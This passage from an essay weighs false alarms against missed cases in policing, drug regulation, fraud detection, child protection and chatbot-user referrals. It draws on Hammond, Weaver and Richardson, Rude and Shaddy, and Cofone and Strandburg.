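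It also matters who suffers from each error. A woman with a suspected ovarian tumour would herself suffer from either an unnecessary operation or an undetected cancer, so she can decide how to weigh them. In a criminal trial, the defendant suffers from a false alarm, while unknown future victims suffer from a miss. Adding up these harms treats his loss as justified if it protects them enough, although he never agreed to bear it.

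One reply is that anybody might be falsely accused or become a victim of crime, so a rule that minimises total harm is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. This argument works if people face fairly similar risks. But a man who lives where the police make many arrests is much more likely to be falsely accused than most of the voters who choose the rule.

### Hammond's argument

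The psychologist Kenneth Hammond argued in his 1996 book *Human Judgment and Social Policy* that people can seldom remove uncertainty from public decisions, so some error is inevitable and some injustice unavoidable. Weaver and Richardson, in *Threshold Setting and the Cycling of a Decision Threshold*, illustrate his argument with police searches. An officer can't see whether a stranger is hiding an illegal gun, so she goes by signs such as nervousness or running away. Because some innocent people are nervous and some guilty ones are calm, she will search some innocent people and overlook some guilty ones wherever she sets her threshold.

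Their model covers 100 people a year, half of them guilty, and measures the threshold on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Threshold for a search | Innocent people searched | Guilty people overlooked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 26 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 6 | 7 | 26 |

Hammond expected policy to swing between the two errors. When the police search many innocent people, defenders of civil liberties protest and the threshold rises. The police then miss more guilty people, and people worried about crime demand a lower threshold.

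Hammond's swings did not occur in Weaver and Richardson's simplest model, where the threshold settled at the point where the two groups' protests balanced. When the researchers gave each group a long memory for past errors, or made new rules slow to take effect, the threshold swung, but the swings died away. When people could change sides, there were no swings. Weaver and Richardson chose most of the model's values arbitrarily, and they suggest that random errors could keep disturbing a real policy. So Hammond's swings are possible but do not follow from the two errors alone.

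The threshold at which the protests balance is not necessarily the one that does the least harm. Under the model's equations, if the civil liberties group protested half as strongly, the threshold would fall until the police searched about 19 innocent people a year and missed about 12 guilty ones.

The economist Arnold Kling also complains that politicians focus on one error at a time and overreact to the latest. He adds that better information can reduce both errors, and Findley wants better investigations and trials for the same reason. Hammond's argument allows for this, since less uncertainty would mean less injustice. In criminal cases, one improvement can often prevent both errors, because a court that convicts an innocent person usually leaves the guilty one free.

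### Drug approval

A drug regulator faces the same conflict. Suppose it is looking for drugs that do more harm than good. It raises a false alarm when it keeps a good drug off the market, and it misses a case when it approves a bad one. (Researchers who are looking for drugs that work use the terms the other way round.)

The harm from an approved drug is much easier to see than the harm from delaying a good one. A patient who has a heart attack after taking a drug may suspect it, and her doctor can report it. If a patient dies while a good drug is awaiting approval, the death certificate lists her disease, and her family may never hear of the drug.

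Suppose a regulator has ten new drugs to consider. Nine would each save 200 lives a year, and the tenth would kill 1,000 people before anyone withdrew it. Another year of tests on all ten would expose the bad drug and prevent the 1,000 deaths, but 1,800 patients would die waiting for the other nine. An official who skipped the tests could face an inquiry into the 1,000 deaths, while an official who ordered the tests would probably get no complaints.

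American drug policy has moved in both directions. Around 1960, thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, were born with severe defects after their mothers took the sedative thalidomide. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved it for sale, but Congress still tightened the rules in 1962, requiring companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters because people were dying while they waited for treatments, and in 1992 the agency introduced a faster route for drugs against serious diseases. In 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller the FDA had approved in 1999, because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Congress gave the agency more power over drugs already on sale in 2007.

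This looks like Hammond's swing, but three selected episodes can suggest a pattern that the full history doesn't support. Unlike people who will fall ill next year, the AIDS protesters already knew that they were ill and which drugs they were waiting for, so they could organise and make the delay visible.

The 1992 change lowered the threshold for approval by letting the FDA accept early evidence, but it also let the agency require the company to finish testing the drug and withdraw approval if the later results were poor. This makes a mistaken approval easier to correct, although it can't help patients whom the drug has already harmed.

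### Preventing errors and correcting them

People's preferences seem to change once an error has happened. *Do we prefer preventing mistakes or fixing them?* (Young, 2024) describes studies by Eitan Rude and Franklin Shaddy of the University of California, Los Angeles, with almost 3,500 adults in the United States. In one scenario, a company cut the pay of poor salespeople or gave bonuses to good ones. Others concerned insurance premiums for safe and reckless drivers, and fines or credits for water use. Some participants read that the scheme was still planned, so its mistakes could be prevented, while others read that it had already taken effect, so its mistakes would have to be fixed. They then rated how important it was to deal with each kind of mistake.

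| | More important to prevent than to fix | More important to fix than to prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punishments | Sparing someone who deserves one | Punishing someone who doesn't |
| Rewards | Rewarding someone who doesn't deserve it | Failing to reward someone who does |

Rude and Shaddy conclude that people support harsher policies in principle than in practice. A further study gave some evidence of why. Once the punishments had happened, good salespeople who had lost pay seemed more vivid and real to participants than poor ones who had gone unpunished.

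The table compares prevention with correction, so it does not show that people think leaving a poor worker unpunished is worse than punishing a good one. The stakes were also small, and as Young notes, people may well feel differently about wrongful murder convictions.

Still, the pattern could help produce the swings Hammond expected. Voters may support strict rules against fraud while they are thinking about cheats, then turn against the rules when they first meet people who were falsely accused. They may also accept a harsh rule because they assume someone will correct its mistakes, but in Michigan most people wrongly found to have committed fraud never appealed.

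### Errors that favour powerful groups

Which error an official prefers may also depend on who suffers from it. Cofone and Strandburg treat anyone who runs a decision system as an agent who should act for the public but also has private interests. They call a decision positive if it benefits the person judged, so wrongly releasing a dangerous defendant is a false positive in their terms. For a court trying to detect danger, the same error is a false negative.

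With the terms converted, Cofone and Strandburg argue that decision-makers may ignore misses among members of a dominant group but are unlikely to tolerate many false alarms. A court might overlook a high rate of mistaken predictions that white defendants are safe to release. It would be much less likely to keep a system that needlessly jailed many of them, because people with money and influence complain effectively. Cofone and Strandburg also cite surveys suggesting that drug use is about equally common across ethnic groups in the United States. Since the police concentrate on African Americans, they miss a larger share of drug offences among everyone else.

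In child protection, public records hold more information about poor families, so a model is likely to miss more abuse in richer families. This error may benefit the parents but not their children.

Their example of the opposite error is PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will occur. Between 99.4 and 99.9 per cent of its predictions were wrong, depending on the type of crime. They argue that police departments complain when the software misses a crime but not when it sends officers to the wrong place, and that the people who live there have no say. Even useful software will get most predictions of a rare event wrong, so the figure alone does not prove their point about motives, but it does show how many false alarms a buyer may accept when other people suffer from them.

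Cofone and Strandburg want agencies and companies to publish their false-positive and false-negative rates for each social group. If one rate is much higher than the other, or the rates differ strongly between groups, the decision-maker would have to justify them or disclose more about the system. Publishing the rates doesn't reveal trade secrets or help anyone cheat.

Cofone and Strandburg's test will sometimes raise suspicion where nobody has behaved badly. As the COMPAS dispute showed, false alarm rates can differ between groups simply because their base rates differ. The test can also fail to raise suspicion when it should, because missed cases that nobody investigates never enter the figures, so a group that benefits from them will look law-abiding. Published rates are therefore a good reason to ask questions, which is mainly how Cofone and Strandburg want to use them, but someone also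 has to check unflagged cases in every group.

### What each argument depends on

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because each depends on features that only some decisions have.

| Decision | Who suffers from a false alarm | Who suffers from a miss | Does the state use force or penalties? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall after a mammogram | The woman | The same woman | No |
| Investigation of a family | The parents and the child | The child | To some extent |
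| Detention before trial | The defendant | Future victims and the court | Yes |
| Finding of benefit fraud | The claimant | The public | Yes |
| Referral of a chatbot user | The user | Future victims | If the police act |

Blackstone argued that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, but his argument depends mostly on state coercion. Few people would want a hospital to miss ten cancers to spare one woman a needless recall. The argument is much stronger for a fraud penalty, which is a punishment even if an agency imposes it without a trial. It also applies to needless detention before trial, which takes away the same liberty as a prison sentence even if it is called a precaution. It is weaker for a phone call to check a claim, which neither punishes nor detains anyone.

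The argument for precaution holds only when a missed case would be much more severe and much harder to reverse than a false alarm. A school shooting is grave and irreversible, so weak evidence of one can justify a response, if that response is as mild and easy to put right as a phone call from an officer.

Adding up the harms of missed cases and false alarms is easiest to defend when the same person faces both errors, as in breast screening. At a child protection hotline, the child faces both, but a needless investigation also harms the parents. When the errors fall on entirely different people, an agency needs a further reason for making one group bear the risk, and a smaller total harm is a weak reason if that group had no say in the rule.

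The chance of later correction can support either preference. A false alarm is more tolerable if the person affected can appeal quickly, and a miss is more tolerable if the agency will look at the case again before much harm is done. But needlessly detained defendants and wrongly reported chatbot users may have no way to show that an error occurred. An agency that relies on appeals to excuse its false alarms should be able to show how many false alarms those appeals have corrected.
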